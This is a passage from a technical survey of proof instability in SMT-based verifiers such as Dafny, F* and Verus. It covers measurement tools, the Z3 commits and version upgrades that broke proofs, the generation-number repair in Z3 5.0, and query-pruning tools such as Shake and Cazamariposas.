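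They also took 24 Boogie programs that Dafny had generated and that Boogie could verify, and made 100 equivalent variants of each. Six programs had at least one variant that Boogie rejected, and on average, a third of those six programs' variants failed. In a separate test, just joining two preconditions with "and" made verification fail for eight of the 24. These are rates per program, with a 20-second limit and a 2017 version of Boogie, so they aren't comparable with Mariposa's rates per query.

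### Measuring the variation

Dafny users can look for unstable proofs with the command `measure-complexity`, which verifies each definition several times. Each run uses a new seed to rename and reorder the parts of the query and to set Z3's own random choices, so it combines the three changes that Mariposa applied separately. The command can also record how many resource units each run uses, which are the steps that Z3 counts.

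Dafny's developers ran `measure-complexity` on `add2`, a revised version of the fraction example. This version sets r to `x + y` directly, drops the `Rational` postcondition, and asserts two intermediate equations like those in a handwritten proof. Dafny 4.3.0 accepts it, but two of the five `measure-complexity` runs failed. Both failures took more computation than any of the successes, one of them far more. The program also remained sensitive to edits. Adding `assert r == x + y`, which now only repeats the line that defines r, made Dafny 4.3.0 reject it.

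A wide spread in resource counts across runs can be a warning even when every run succeeds. In Dafny's documentation, the developers recommend keeping the coefficient of variation of the resource count below 20%. In their example, an assertion that converts a number between integers and bit vectors (fixed-length strings of bits) reaches 47% over ten runs. It also uses more resources than any other assertion in its method.

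DARUM, the tool that the Consensys developer released, is based on the observation that resource use often falls into separate clusters across verification runs. For one piece of code, some runs took about 7 seconds and others around 800, with hardly any in between. If 99 runs use 1,000 units and one uses 10, the average of 990.1 hides the fact that one run needed only a hundredth of the resources. DARUM therefore compares the lowest resource use with the highest.

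*A quick walkthrough of using DARUM to find and fix brittleness* applies the tool to a verified model of the Ethereum virtual machine, which executes code on the Ethereum blockchain. One function, `Bytecode.Not`, flips every bit of a 256-bit number. Verification ran out of resources in all ten runs with a limit of 10 million units. With a limit of 100 million, one run in 100 succeeded, using 89 million. The developer remembered having seen the function verify faster than that, so he tried 300 runs with a limit of 3 million. One succeeded, using about 1 million. The usual runs would have needed roughly 100 times as many units or more, since they reached the 100 million limit without finishing.

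A handful of reruns would almost certainly have missed it. If an outcome has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that k runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^k$$

The outcome can be a rare success, as here, or a rare failure of a proof that usually passes:

| Probability of the rare outcome | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 98% | 97% | 72% |
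| 1 in 100 | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 35% | under 0.01% |

The default ten runs would find a 1-in-300 route only about 3% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 900 runs. The 1-in-300 figure is rough because it rests on a single success, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54.

### Why an unchanged file usually keeps its verdict

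Ordinary verification shows much less of this variation than `measure-complexity` does. Dafny starts from random seed 0 by default, according to *A quick walkthrough of using DARUM to find and fix brittleness*, so the code is the only source of randomness. The walkthrough is by an outside user, but its claim fits Dafny's documentation, which describes the resource count as deterministic. The count could not be deterministic if Dafny drew a new seed each time.

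An unchanged file therefore tends to get the same verdict as long as the version, platform and limits stay the same, but an edit can change the verdict even when it doesn't change the file's meaning. If a proof has a pass rate of 70%, about three in ten equivalent versions of the text fail, and each of those tends to fail every time it is rerun. This matters when the verdict is used as a training reward.

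Some variation between runs remains. With a limit in seconds, the verdict on a slow proof can depend on how busy the computer is. Chen and Furia therefore repeated their experiments ten times and counted a timeout only if all ten runs timed out. Dafny's editor support was another source of variation, because it could reuse a solver process after the user had changed the document. Dafny 4.7.0 stopped this reuse, which brought the editor's behaviour closer to the command line's.

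Developers find it hard to tell such effects from those of their own edits. *Introducing DARUM* compares these developers to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which repeated whatever they had happened to be doing when food arrived. A developer adds an assertion, the proof passes, and the developer forms a theory about what helps Dafny verify code. If the next edit or two seem to confirm the theory, the developer keeps following it.

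*Dafny 3.4.0*, a release announcement by atomb, lists a feature that prevents certain kinds of edits from changing how a proof verifies. The protection is only partial, because edits still change the verdict on `add` in version 3.13.1.

### What Dafny users do about it

Most remedies give the solver less information. By default, Dafny makes a function's body available wherever the program calls that function, along with the bodies of any functions it calls in turn. The keyword `opaque` hides a body, and `reveal` makes it available at a chosen point. According to Dafny's *Release Notes*, version 4.8.0 added a `hide` statement, which does the reverse of `reveal` at a particular place in a proof.

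The size of the reduction depends on what the user hides. In a small example about web addresses in Dafny's guide, making two definitions opaque reduces the units used from 87,755 to 83,911, or about 4%. The blog post shows a larger reduction in a proof by induction of the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. The proof needs one lemma for n = 0 and another for larger n. With both lemmas available throughout, it uses over a million units. Calling each lemma only in the case that needs it reduces this to about 100,000. If the user keeps the two cases but moves both calls back to the top, the proof again uses over a million.

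Smaller lemmas also stabilized the fraction example. A third version, `add3`, moves three steps of the argument into separate lemmas, whose proofs can use only the facts each lemma lists. The unused variable and the redundant assertion no longer cause problems, and neither does restoring the `Rational` postcondition. All five runs with `measure-complexity` passed, but this is weak evidence of stability, since five passes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%. Two other results are better evidence: the five runs used nearly the same amount of solver resources, and Dafny 3.13.1 and all four releases from 4.0.0 to 4.3.0 accept the program.

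Users can also tell Dafny to check each assertion in its own query. In the DARUM measurements, this typically took about ten times as much solver work as checking a method's assertions together, but the amount varied less. For `Bytecode.Not`, the separate queries took a fairly steady 2.5 million units in total, while the combined query usually exceeded 100 million. Isolating assertions can also make a proof fail. *Some further details on how Darum works* suggests this is because the solver may derive useful facts while proving one assertion and then lack them when it starts the next one separately.

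The separate queries showed that the trouble in `Bytecode.Not` came from a conversion between bit vectors and integers. The developer fixed it in the code rather than the proof, replacing the bitwise operation with a subtraction from the largest 256-bit number, which gives the same result. The file then consistently verified in five seconds.

Dafny's developers have based style rules on such experience. They recommend making functions opaque by default, proving one property per lemma, and setting a resource limit and keeping proofs that exceed it out of the project. `rat` is a type defined by a condition, which they advise against except for simple ranges of integers. They also prefer lemmas about particular values to lemmas that begin with "for all". When a Z3 upgrade broke a proof in Dafny's own library, they replaced a general lemma about multiplication with a version that takes the three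 numbers as parameters, and the proof passed reliably again.

The evidence from larger projects is mostly developers' own accounts. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*. Three had not run into unstable proofs, probably because their proofs were simple. Another spent a month on a major restructuring to deal with unstable proofs. Eight controlled which facts were available to the solver, and several thought that disciplined proof writing made the problem manageable.

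Their practices sometimes conflicted. Six added assertions as hints, but two of them also removed assertions to give the solver less to process. Some set a low resource limit so that resource-intensive proofs would fail early. Nobody had a reliable way to choose the limit, though, and two had to raise it as their projects grew. One of those two doubted that his methods would still work if his project doubled in size.

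*Helping users to reduce Brittleness in their Dafny programs*, a talk at a Dafny workshop in January 2025, reported that language features users apply by hand had a "significant impact" on code in large-scale use at a cloud provider. Its abstract gives no figures. The worked examples show that these techniques can stabilize a particular proof, but neither they nor the interviews measure how much the techniques improve pass rates across a whole project.

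## F*, Verus and upgrades of Z3

Most of the remedies Dafny users rely on give the solver less information, and vWasm, the most stable project in the Mariposa study, took this approach much further. vWasm is a compiler verified in F* that translates WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for web applications, into sandboxed native code. Only four of its 1,755 queries were unstable on the newest Z3 in the study, and none of those four was unstable on the version its developers had used. The developers told Zhou and colleagues that this stability came from several techniques they had developed through experience and applied consistently.

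### How vWasm's developers narrowed the search

Throughout the project, they switched off the part of Z3 that handles nonlinear arithmetic. Z3 then treats a product of two variables as a term with few known properties. If a proof depends on the fact that the product of two positive numbers is positive, the developer has to supply that fact.

They also lowered `fuel`, F*'s limit on unfolding recursive functions, and `ifuel`, a similar limit for inductive data types such as lists. A list is either empty or an element followed by another list, so each unfolding gives the solver another case to split. A lower limit stops the unfolding sooner, but F* may then reject a true statement.

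F* also has ambient lemmas, which enter the solver's context without the programmer calling them. They are convenient, but each one adds a "for all" statement that Z3 may instantiate whenever a matching term appears, even in proofs that don't need it. vWasm's developers used as few ambient lemmas as possible, wrote few quantifiers of their own, and chose good triggers by hand.

For the hardest proofs, vWasm's developers also used tactics, small user-written programs that transform a goal before F* turns it into a query. The tactics normalized terms, which means computing them as far as the definitions allow, so that Z3 didn't have to find those steps itself. The developers had to control the normalization by hand, because neither the original goals nor fully normalized ones gave stable proofs. One likely reason is that full normalization can turn a short expression into a huge one and remove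 the function names that triggers match.

This explanation comes from the developers, and Zhou and colleagues did not test the techniques one at a time. Results from another solver, cvc5, give it some support. When Shah and colleagues evaluated Sundance, cvc5 solved 96.4% of the vWasm queries they tested and Z3 solved 98.8%, although vWasm's developers had worked with Z3. One would expect such a small gap if the queries leave little to a particular solver's heuristics. On DICE*, the other F* project, cvc5 solved 9.0% and Z3 96.8%, partly because the median DICE* query is 14 megabytes and takes several seconds just to read and prepare. Zhou and colleagues doubt that many projects can do so much manual work.

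F* has an option that reruns a query with new seeds and reports how many runs failed. Two failures in ten runs, for example, suggest a pass rate of roughly 80% across seeds. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the option does not rename or reorder anything, unlike Dafny's `measure-complexity`.

### Verus and its preference for quick answers

Zhou, Shah and colleagues ran Mariposa on 7,584 queries from ten Verus projects for *Cazamariposas*, their paper on diagnosing unstable proofs. They found 70 queries (0.9%) unstable and the rest stable. This rate is usually rounded to 1% and compared with the 2.6% in the original Mariposa study, but the two studies differed in their conditions and subject matter. The Verus queries ran on Z3 4.13.0 with a 10-second limit, the default for those projects, whereas the original study used Z3 4.12.1 and allowed 60 seconds. The F* projects in the original study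 had a combined rate of 0.5%, so the figures don't show that Verus is the most stable of the three verifiers.

Verus's design favours small, fast queries. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025) explains that Verus's developers wanted short response times for both successful and failed proofs. According to the Verus guide, it is also better to improve the solver's performance on a proof than to rely on a slow proof.

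When Verus picks triggers automatically, it chooses only a few that are unlikely to enlarge the search much. Dafny's algorithm chooses triggers more liberally, so that newcomers can write proofs without learning about them. Because Verus is more selective, some true assertions need a hint. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a precondition states that every element of a sequence s is even, but Verus can't prove that s[3] leaves no remainder when divided by 2, because the trigger is `is_even(s[i])` and the term `is_even(s[3])` appears nowhere.

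Verus also limits automatic reasoning about equality. Two sequences are equal if they have the same length and the same elements. Z3 doesn't try to prove this for every pair of sequences in a program, because each attempt involves quantifiers and there are too many pairs. The user therefore has to assert the equality a proof needs.

Verus also turns off some of Z3's features. SMT-LIB, a public library of solver benchmarks, includes the settings for a query from VeriSMo, one of the Verus projects. These settings disable nonlinear arithmetic, as in vWasm, and model-based quantifier instantiation, in which the solver builds a candidate counterexample and looks for instances that rule it out. Z3 then depends largely on triggers to create instances.

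Verus queries fail in a way that fits this design. In *Cazamariposas*, 31 of the 70 unstable Verus queries tended to fail quickly with "unknown", while the other 39 ran out of time. Only 98 of the 545 unstable queries from Dafny and F* projects failed quickly. Zhou and colleagues attribute quick failures to missing instances and timeouts to too many irrelevant ones. A verifier that creates few instances should therefore have a larger share of quick failures, although the different time limits make the comparison rough.

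Conservative defaults did not make every proof stable. The Verus lemma `lemma_from_after` was unstable even though its developer had asked for a separate query, a common way to make a proof more stable. The cause was the definition of an unrelated function, `make_stateful_set`, in another package. Hiding that definition stabilized the proof, but the developer would have had trouble guessing this, because the file defines six functions and imports 27 other packages.

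### Letting users choose the facts

A verifier always supplies the solver with some background facts, for example that joining two sequences adds their lengths. Dafny's set is fixed. Verus has a smaller default set, and the broadcast mechanism that Bai and colleagues describe lets users extend it where they need to. Here is a small example in Verus:

```
proof fn pushed_value_is_present(s: Seq<int>) {
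    broadcast use {lemma_seq_contains_after_push};
    let t = s.push(7);
    assert(t.contains(7));
}
```

Without the `broadcast use` line, Verus can't prove the assertion. That line names the lemma that a sequence extended by v contains x exactly when x equals v or the original sequence contained x. Normally, a programmer would call the lemma with particular values. Because its author marked it `broadcast`, the line instead gives the solver the general statement, for all sequences and values, with a trigger that controls when the solver applies it.

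Users can import such a fact for a whole module, one function or the proof of a single assertion, and library authors can bundle related facts into groups. Bai and colleagues suggest starting with a broad group and cutting it down once the proof passes. Verus can help by reading the solver's list of facts used in a successful proof and reporting which imported ones were probably necessary.

They tested the trade-off on four Verus projects by importing 49 facts that Dafny supplies by default and Verus does not. To measure the benefit, they counted the assertions each project needed. A tool removed one assertion at a time, reran the verifier, and restored the assertion only if verification failed. They ran the tool first with the usual context and then with the additional facts.

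| Project | Assertions in the code | Still needed | Still needed with 49 more facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronKV, a key-value store | 646 | 268 | 245 |
| Splinter, a key-value store | 2,678 | 1,158 | 1,130 |
| Anvil, a framework for cluster controllers | 701 | 343 | 336 |
| CapybaraKV, a storage system | 941 | 449 | 415 |

The extra facts made between 2% and 9% of the needed assertions redundant. About 2% of functions took roughly twice as long to verify, and a few slowed down far more, including one in Anvil that went from 3.5 seconds to 43.6. Under a tight time limit, a slowdown like that would turn an acceptance into a rejection.

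Looser triggers had a similar effect. In IronKV, Bai and colleagues told Verus to use every valid trigger for 206 of the project's 261 quantifiers. The number of assertions needed fell from 268 to 235, and only one proof broke. In the other three projects, using every valid trigger throughout caused many failures. Bai and colleagues suspect that a larger search and misguided heuristics were the cause.

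The experiment measured assertions and running time, not pass rates, so it doesn't show how much the broadcast mechanism improves stability. It does show how many assertions a verifier will accept without needing them. Across the four projects, the tool removed 2,748 of 4,966 assertions, or 55%, and the proofs still passed. Some were left over from debugging, and developers had kept others to document how a proof works. Some may also have made a proof more robust, which the tool would not have detected because it checked only that verification still succeeded after each removal.

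### What a new version of Z3 breaks

Upgrading Z3 changes the solver for every proof at once. In Mariposa's three Dafny projects, instability rose noticeably between Z3 4.8.5 (June 2019) and Z3 4.8.8 (May 2020). Across all six projects, 285 queries were stable on 4.8.5 but unstable on 4.8.8.

The two versions of Z3 are 1,453 commits, or recorded code changes, apart. To find which commit made each of the 285 queries unstable, Zhou and colleagues used `git bisect`, which performs a binary search. At each step, Mariposa classifies the query on the version in the middle of the remaining range, and the search continues in the half where the query became unstable. This takes about eleven steps per query.

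| Commit | What it changed | Queries that became unstable |
|---|---|---|
| "local sort" | Sorted the parts of disjunctions; 18 lines added, 3 deleted | 77 |
| "change lt" | Replaced that sorting order with a new one; 8 lines added, 2 deleted | 115 |
| 21 other commits | Various | 65 |
| No single commit found | | 28 |

Z3 flattens nested disjunctions, so "A or (B or C)" becomes the single list "A or B or C". Both commits changed the order of such lists. The order doesn't affect whether the statement is true, but these two small edits account for two-thirds of the queries.

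The search was not perfectly precise. It traced one query to a commit with the message "Update README.md", which can't have affected the solver if it changed only documentation. Mariposa tests a sample of mutants, so a query close to a threshold can also change category by chance. This doesn't threaten the main result, because chance would not assign 192 queries to two related commits.

Z3's developers were already investigating why F* queries had begun to fail when Zhou and colleagues contacted them, and they had identified the same two commits. They have since merged a fix. The Verus settings recorded in SMT-LIB include an option that turns off the sorting of disjunctions, probably in response to the same problem. Z3's fix came after version 4.12.1, so it could not have helped in the Mariposa study. The number of unstable queries does not seem to have fallen since. *Cazamariposas*, which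 used Z3 4.13.0, lists 545 from the five Dafny and F* projects, compared with 449 in the earlier study, although the two studies may have prepared the queries differently.

The 285 queries had passed Mariposa's full test on Z3 4.8.5, which runs shuffled, renamed and reseeded copies of each query. Stability on one version of Z3 therefore doesn't guarantee stability on the next. Running these copies can show that a proof passed by luck under the current solver, but not that it depends on a heuristic the next release will change.

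Teams often respond by staying on an old version of Z3. In 2023, F* was still using the four-year-old Z3 4.8.5, and Dafny had only just moved on from it. Verus builds with one specific version. When the project moved to Z3 4.12.5, Lattuada, one of its developers, warned users that changed heuristics might break existing proofs. He expected limited breakage but said they might have to tweak some functions.

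Verus's next Z3 upgrade, to version 4.16.0 in 2026, broke proofs in its standard library, its tests and six downstream projects, according to Shah and colleagues. They cite the Verus pull request for the upgrade, by Bryan Parno, a co-author of their paper. They don't give the number of broken proofs or unaffected projects, so we can't calculate a failure rate. They also don't say whether the new version accepts some equivalent forms of these proofs, which it must for the failures to count as spurious.

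### Proofs fitted to a solver without anyone intending it

Z3 could solve every query in a finished project because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a developer would have rewritten any other query before committing the code. Developers edit a proof until the verifier accepts it and then stop, so the proofs that survive are those that suit Z3's heuristics, even if the developers know nothing about those heuristics. Some will be solver-fitted proofs, which pass under one solver version, seed or wording and often fail under equivalent ones. The verifiers' developers add to this by tuning encodings, triggers and options to Z3.

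Comparisons with other solvers are consistent with this account. Shah and colleagues ran Z3 and Alt-Ergo, another solver for program verification, with proof production turned off. Z3 solved 98.0% of Dafny queries and Alt-Ergo solved 70.4%. On a set of newer Verus queries, they solved 99.8% and 82.8%. Z3 also has more mature heuristics for quantifiers, so its lead can't all be due to fitting.

When Shah and colleagues had Z3 write out its proofs, the share of Dafny queries it solved within 60 seconds fell from 98.0% to 66.5%, slightly below cvc5's 69.8% under the same requirement. Some of the drop is due to the time it takes to write proofs. But Zhou and colleagues also found in *Cazamariposas* that turning on proof output often changes the path of Z3's search, so that it fails on queries it could otherwise solve.

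The upgrade results may also arise because newer versions of Z3 are worse at queries of this kind, in which case proofs written on a newer version would be just as unstable. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to develop proofs on a new version and test them on an old one. vWasm and the Serval version of Komodo stayed stable on every version of Z3, which is evidence against a uniform decline. Proofs also seem to be only modestly fitted to a particular version, since a Z3 release from years after these projects still solves 98.0% of the Dafny queries Shah and colleagues tested, at least in their original wording.

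Training on a verifier reward resembles this process in that accepted attempts shape later ones, but the verdict does not show how narrowly they passed. Neither process removes text just because it is unnecessary. The redundant assertions in the Verus projects show this for human developers.

But human developers also have to maintain their proofs. They have to repair an unstable one when it breaks after a colleague edits the file or the project upgrades its solver, and enough breakage can lead a team to adopt rules like vWasm's. They can also reject a fix that works but makes no sense to them. A reward computed once, on one version of Z3, doesn't account for any of these later problems.

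In a human project, selecting for proofs that pass mainly affects individual proofs, although developers do pick up habits from what passes. Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes all later proofs, so a habit it reinforces on one task can spread to others. Whether trained models acquire habits fitted to the solver in this way is a separate empirical question. If they do, and training uses the same Z3 version throughout, the habits that depend on that version would show up only when someone checked the model's proofs with another version.

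## Why Z3 answers equivalent queries differently, and how far this can be repaired

The two Z3 commits that made 192 queries unstable changed only the order of a list, so later steps in the solver must depend on that order. In *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) identified and repaired one such step, the rule that limits how far Z3 follows a chain of quantifier instances.

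### How the order of exploration changes the answer

An instance of a "for all" statement often contains new terms that match a trigger and lead to further instances. Z3 caps the depth of these chains so they can't run forever. It gives each term a *generation number*, which is 0 for terms in the original query. A new term in an instance gets the generation number of the term that matched the trigger, plus the *weight* of the "for all" statement, which is normally 1. Z3 doesn't create the instance if this sum exceeds a threshold, which Dafny sets to 100.

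A cap on depth seems safer than a cap on the total number of instances. With a cap on the total, the solver could use up its whole allowance in one part of the search before reaching the instance it needs. But the depth of a term can also depend on the order of the search, as an example from Cebeci and colleagues shows. The threshold is 3:

```
(1)  for all x:  f(f(x)) > f(x+2) > f(x)     trigger f(x), weight 3
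(2)  for all x:  f(x+1) > f(x)               trigger f(x), weight 1
(3)  f(0) > 0
(4)  f(3) < 0
```

These lines contradict each other. Line 2 with x = 0, 1 and 2 gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0), and f(0) is positive, so f(3) can't be negative. The proof doesn't need line 1. Each instance of line 1 creates two new terms that match the trigger again, so it has a higher weight to keep Z3 from generating too many instances.

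The last step of the proof, f(3) > f(2), is an instance of line 2 that Z3 creates when f(2) matches the trigger. Z3 can reach f(2) in two ways:

| How Z3 reaches f(2) | Generation of f(2) | Sum for the instance f(3) > f(2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2 twice, through f(1) | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3, allowed | unsat |
| Line 1 once, directly from f(0) | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4, blocked | unknown |

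If Z3 applies line 1 first and keeps the number 3 for f(2), it can't finish the proof. Line 1 with x = 1 would give the missing step, f(3) > f(1), but its sum is also 4. A new seed or a different order of assertions can therefore change the answer, even though the threshold and the formulas stay the same.

The same thing can happen when every weight is 1. To avoid duplicate work, Z3 matches only one of several terms it has found to be equal. In a second example, the query implies g(0) = g(1), so f(g(0)) and f(g(1)) are equal and Z3 can use either. But g(0) is in the original query, while g(1) first appears at generation 2. If Z3 uses f(g(1)), the next term in the chain gets generation 3 instead of 2, and Z3 stops one instance short of the contradiction.

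Cebeci and colleagues don't regard this as an ordinary programming error. As far as they know, nobody had defined exactly what a generation number should represent, and other leading solvers have the same ambiguity.

### The repair in Z3 5.0

They define a term's generation number as the smallest number that any derivation gives it. In the first example, f(2) therefore has the number 2, whichever derivation Z3 finds first. When Z3 finds a shorter derivation of an existing term, it now lowers the term's number and keeps the lower number after backtracking. Terms that apply the same function to equal arguments share the lowest number among them.

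Cebeci and colleagues argue that an abstract solver with this rule is *confluent*, here meaning that no step it takes can make a reachable conflict unreachable. If the solver could have found a proof at the start, it can still find one later, so it never ends with "unknown" on that query. They call the paper work in progress, and some of its proofs are only sketched. Z3's code also differs slightly from the model, because when a term's number falls, Z3 doesn't update the numbers of terms already derived from that term.

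They tested the repair on a set of 60 unstable queries from the Mariposa project, mostly from Dafny programs. They discarded five because of memory crashes or malformed mutants. They ran each of the remaining 55 in 100 versions, the original and 99 mutants, with a 60-second limit.

| Result over 5,500 runs | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown" answers | 489 | 29 |
| Timeouts | 1,813 | 1,779 |
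| Queries with both "unsat" and "unknown" answers | 27 | 4 |

The number of "unknown" answers fell by 94%, but the number of timeouts barely changed. A verifier rejects the program in both cases, so a reward based on its verdict treats both as failures. Together, these failures fell from 2,302 to 1,808, or from 42% of runs to 33%. The last row of the table leaves out any query that produces a mix of proofs and timeouts, so more than four of the 55 queries may still get different verdicts.

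Timeouts are the more common failure. Of the 615 unstable queries that Zhou and colleagues collected for *Cazamariposas*, only 129 failed quickly with "unknown", so the repair should help directly with about a fifth of them.

The repair did not slow Z3 overall in tests on the SMT-LIB benchmarks. An earlier design caused 32% more timeouts than the old Z3 because it searched each group of equal terms for the lowest number every time it needed one. The repair avoids this by storing one number per group. Z3 has included the repair since version 5.0, but Verus's 2026 upgrade was to version 4.16.0, which does not have it.

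### Is instability unavoidable?

Many researchers attribute instability to undecidability, which forces solvers to rely on incomplete heuristics. A trivial edit may then turn a query the heuristics can prove into one they can't. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) give this explanation in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*. On this view, verifiers have to be designed around the problem, for example by restricting programs to decidable logic, as Serval does, or by giving the solver fewer facts, as vWasm's developers did. The first approach limits what developers can express, and the second requires them to write more of the proof themselves.

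In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (SMT Workshop 2025), Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues doubt that this trade-off is necessary. They accept that solvers need heuristics and that some instability may be unavoidable in general. But only a few verifiers are in use today, and each generates queries in a particular style, so they conjecture that most of the instability users encounter comes from fixable engineering problems.

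A solver can be stable even if undecidability keeps it from being complete. One that always answered "unknown" would be stable, though it would prove nothing. A more useful one could first rewrite each query into a standard form, so that renamed or reordered copies became identical, and then search for a proof as usual. It would still fail to prove some true statements, but its result would be the same for every copy. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a standard form exists, although computing it may take a very long time.

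The limits of computation do rule out stability under every edit that preserves logical meaning. All queries whose correct answer is "unsat" are logically equivalent, so a solver that gave the same answer to every equivalent query would have to prove all of them or none, and no practical solver can prove all of them. Users could in principle get stability under renaming and reordering. Source edits such as the extra variable in Dafny's `add` function lie somewhere between these two cases.

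Amrollahi and colleagues point to another obstacle, which exists even for decidable problems. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, and solvers avoid this only by making good guesses early. A small change in the input can make the search take exponentially longer, which explains why running times vary so much and suggests that timeouts will be harder to eliminate than "unknown" answers.

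### What eleven case studies can show

To test their conjecture, Cebeci and colleagues examined 11 queries by hand. Four came from an early version of TPot, a verifier for C code, four from bug reports or emails about queries from the verifiers Dafny, Verus and Ivy, and three from the Mariposa benchmark. For an unstable query, they typically looked for one version that passed and one that failed, and compared the solver's logs to find where the runs first diverged. They then changed Z3 so that both runs behaved alike at that point, and repeated this until both passed.

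| Cause | Queries | What stabilized them |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in Z3 | 6 | Three fixes to Z3's code |
| Unsuitable settings | 2 | One changed setting for each query |
| Triggers that didn't work as the verifier's developers expected | 3 | Rewriting triggers, or removing an unnecessary "for all" statement |

One of the bugs affected a shortcut for reasoning about equality. Z3 can add a fact such as "if p and q are equal, then their locations are equal" so that it doesn't have to derive it again in every case. It added these facts but didn't mark the new equalities as relevant, so the arithmetic component never received them. Fixing this cut the time for every mutant of one TPot query from a 60-second timeout to less than a second. Fixing a related bug did the same for two other TPot queries.

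A threshold set too low made `lemma_2toX` unstable. This Dafny lemma states the values of seven powers of 2, up to 2^64. Z3 has to unfold a recursive definition n times to calculate 2^n, but Dafny's threshold of 100 allowed at most 32 unfoldings in a chain, so Z3 couldn't calculate 2^60 or 2^64 from scratch. It could prove the lemma only if it worked on the smaller powers first and then reused their unfoldings. The search order depended on the seed, so the verdict did too. Raising the threshold to 200 made the query stable.

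The third cause involves *relevancy filtering*, which hides facts from parts of the solver when they don't matter in the current case. Consider this query:

```
(1)  A(0) or B(0)
(2)  for all x:  not A(x) and not B(x)       trigger A(x)
```

Line 2 with x = 0 contradicts line 1. Since A(0) appears in line 1, one would expect it to match the trigger and produce that instance. Whether it does depends on Z3's first guess:

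| First guess | What follows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A(0) is true | A(0) is relevant and matches the trigger | unsat |
| B(0) is false | A(0) must be true, so it matches the trigger | unsat |
| B(0) is true | Line 1 holds whatever A(0) is, so Z3 hides A(0) | unknown |
| A(0) is false | B(0) must be true, so Z3 again hides A(0) | unknown |

Cebeci and colleagues modified Z3 to make all four guesses equally likely, so each answer has a probability of one half. Unmodified Z3 first guesses "false", whatever the seed. Some variants of the query therefore seem to pass every time and others to fail every time, so trying new seeds would not reveal the problem.

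Relevancy filtering works as designed, and Dafny depends on it. Switching it off also stabilizes `lemma_2toX` but makes most other Dafny queries run out of control.

These cases show that instability that looks like bad luck can have a specific, repairable cause, but they don't show how often it does. Cebeci and colleagues chose the queries unsystematically, starting with examples that puzzled them and then adding reported problems and some of the simpler Mariposa queries. Even if the 11 cases had been a random sample, repairing all 11 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about a quarter of all cases being beyond repair. None of the 11 was caused by a matching loop, although Dafny's developers found in 2016 that matching loops caused many spurious failures.

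Only six of the 11 queries became stable through a change to the solver. For three others, the remedy was to change the query to suit Z3's behaviour, as the opposing view recommends. The work took a few months of training and then several days per query.

The repair of generation numbers is better evidence for the conjecture, because it removed a general cause instead of a fault in one query, and it stopped 23 of 27 affected benchmark queries from returning a mixture of "unsat" and "unknown". No change to the solver has produced a comparable result for timeouts.

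### Removing facts the proof doesn't need

Other researchers have changed the query instead of the solver. Zhou and colleagues first measured how much of a typical query Z3 uses. When Z3 proves a query, it can report an *unsat core*, the assertions it used in the proof. Across five Dafny and F* projects, the median share of assertions in the core ranged from 0.06% to 3.76%. The highest figure was for vWasm, whose developers had already cut down the context by hand.

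They then gave Z3 only the core. This stabilized 78.3% of 545 unstable queries, and 99.5% of the stable queries remained stable. Irrelevant facts are therefore a major source of instability, but removing them this way isn't a practical remedy, because Z3 can report a core only after it has found a proof.

Their tool Shake estimates which facts are relevant without needing a proof. Its simplest version starts with a list of the names in the goal and assigns distance 1 to every assertion that contains at least one of them. It then adds the names in those assertions to the list, assigns distance 2 to any further assertions that contain a listed name, and so on. In the query for `UpperBound`, the invariant and the definition of `new_ub` have distance 1 because they share names with the goal. An axiom about joining strings would be further away, or Shake might never reach it.

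This version reaches too much too quickly, because a single long axiom can add many names at once. The full version therefore ignores the names inside a "for all" statement until the list contains every name in one of the statement's triggers. That is roughly when the solver could start to use the statement.

Shake then removes everything beyond a chosen distance. For Komodo's Dafny queries, the furthest fact in the core had a median distance of 2, while the furthest in the whole query had a median distance of 8, so there was plenty to remove. With a suitable cut-off for each query, Shake stabilized 29.7% of the unstable queries on Z3 and 41.3% on cvc5. These figures aren't directly comparable because the cvc5 test left out the many queries that cvc5 couldn't solve. The simplest version stabilized only 11% on Z3.

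On Z3, Shake stabilized 37.9% of the unstable queries in one version of VeriBetrKV, 5% in DICE*, and none of the four in vWasm. It did poorly on DICE* because certain names appear almost everywhere in F* queries and connect unrelated facts. Ignoring names that occur in more than 15% of the assertions made Shake six times as effective there.

The cut-off comes from the core of an earlier, successful proof of the same procedure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier could store it with the source code, so that the proof survives later edits. A newly written program has no earlier proof from which to take a cut-off. Shake can run without a cut-off, removing only the facts it never reaches, but Zhou and colleagues tested that mode for speed and not for stability.

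### Finding the statement behind the failure

Cazamariposas repairs queries one at a time, after they turn out to be unstable. It compares the instances of "for all" statements that Z3 created for a mutant that passes with those it created for a mutant that fails. If the proof contains instances that are missing from the failed run, the solver may have needed them. If the failed run contains many instances of a statement that the proof didn't need, creating them may have wasted the solver's time.

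In the Dafny and F* queries, the median number of instances was 4,587 for failures that ended quickly with "unknown" and 270,396 for timeouts. For timeouts, counting each statement's instances can point to the wrong statement, because one statement's instances often cause thousands of instances of other statements. Cazamariposas therefore also traces which instances led to which, and gives each statement a share of the excess it later caused.

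Cazamariposas then tries to repair the query by deleting a suspect statement, adding the instances that the successful proof used, or replacing the statement with those instances. These edits add only what already follows from the query, so a proof of the edited version is also valid for the original. The tool tries up to ten edits to a single statement, then up to ten edits to pairs of statements. It runs the full Mariposa test on each edited query to check whether it is stable.

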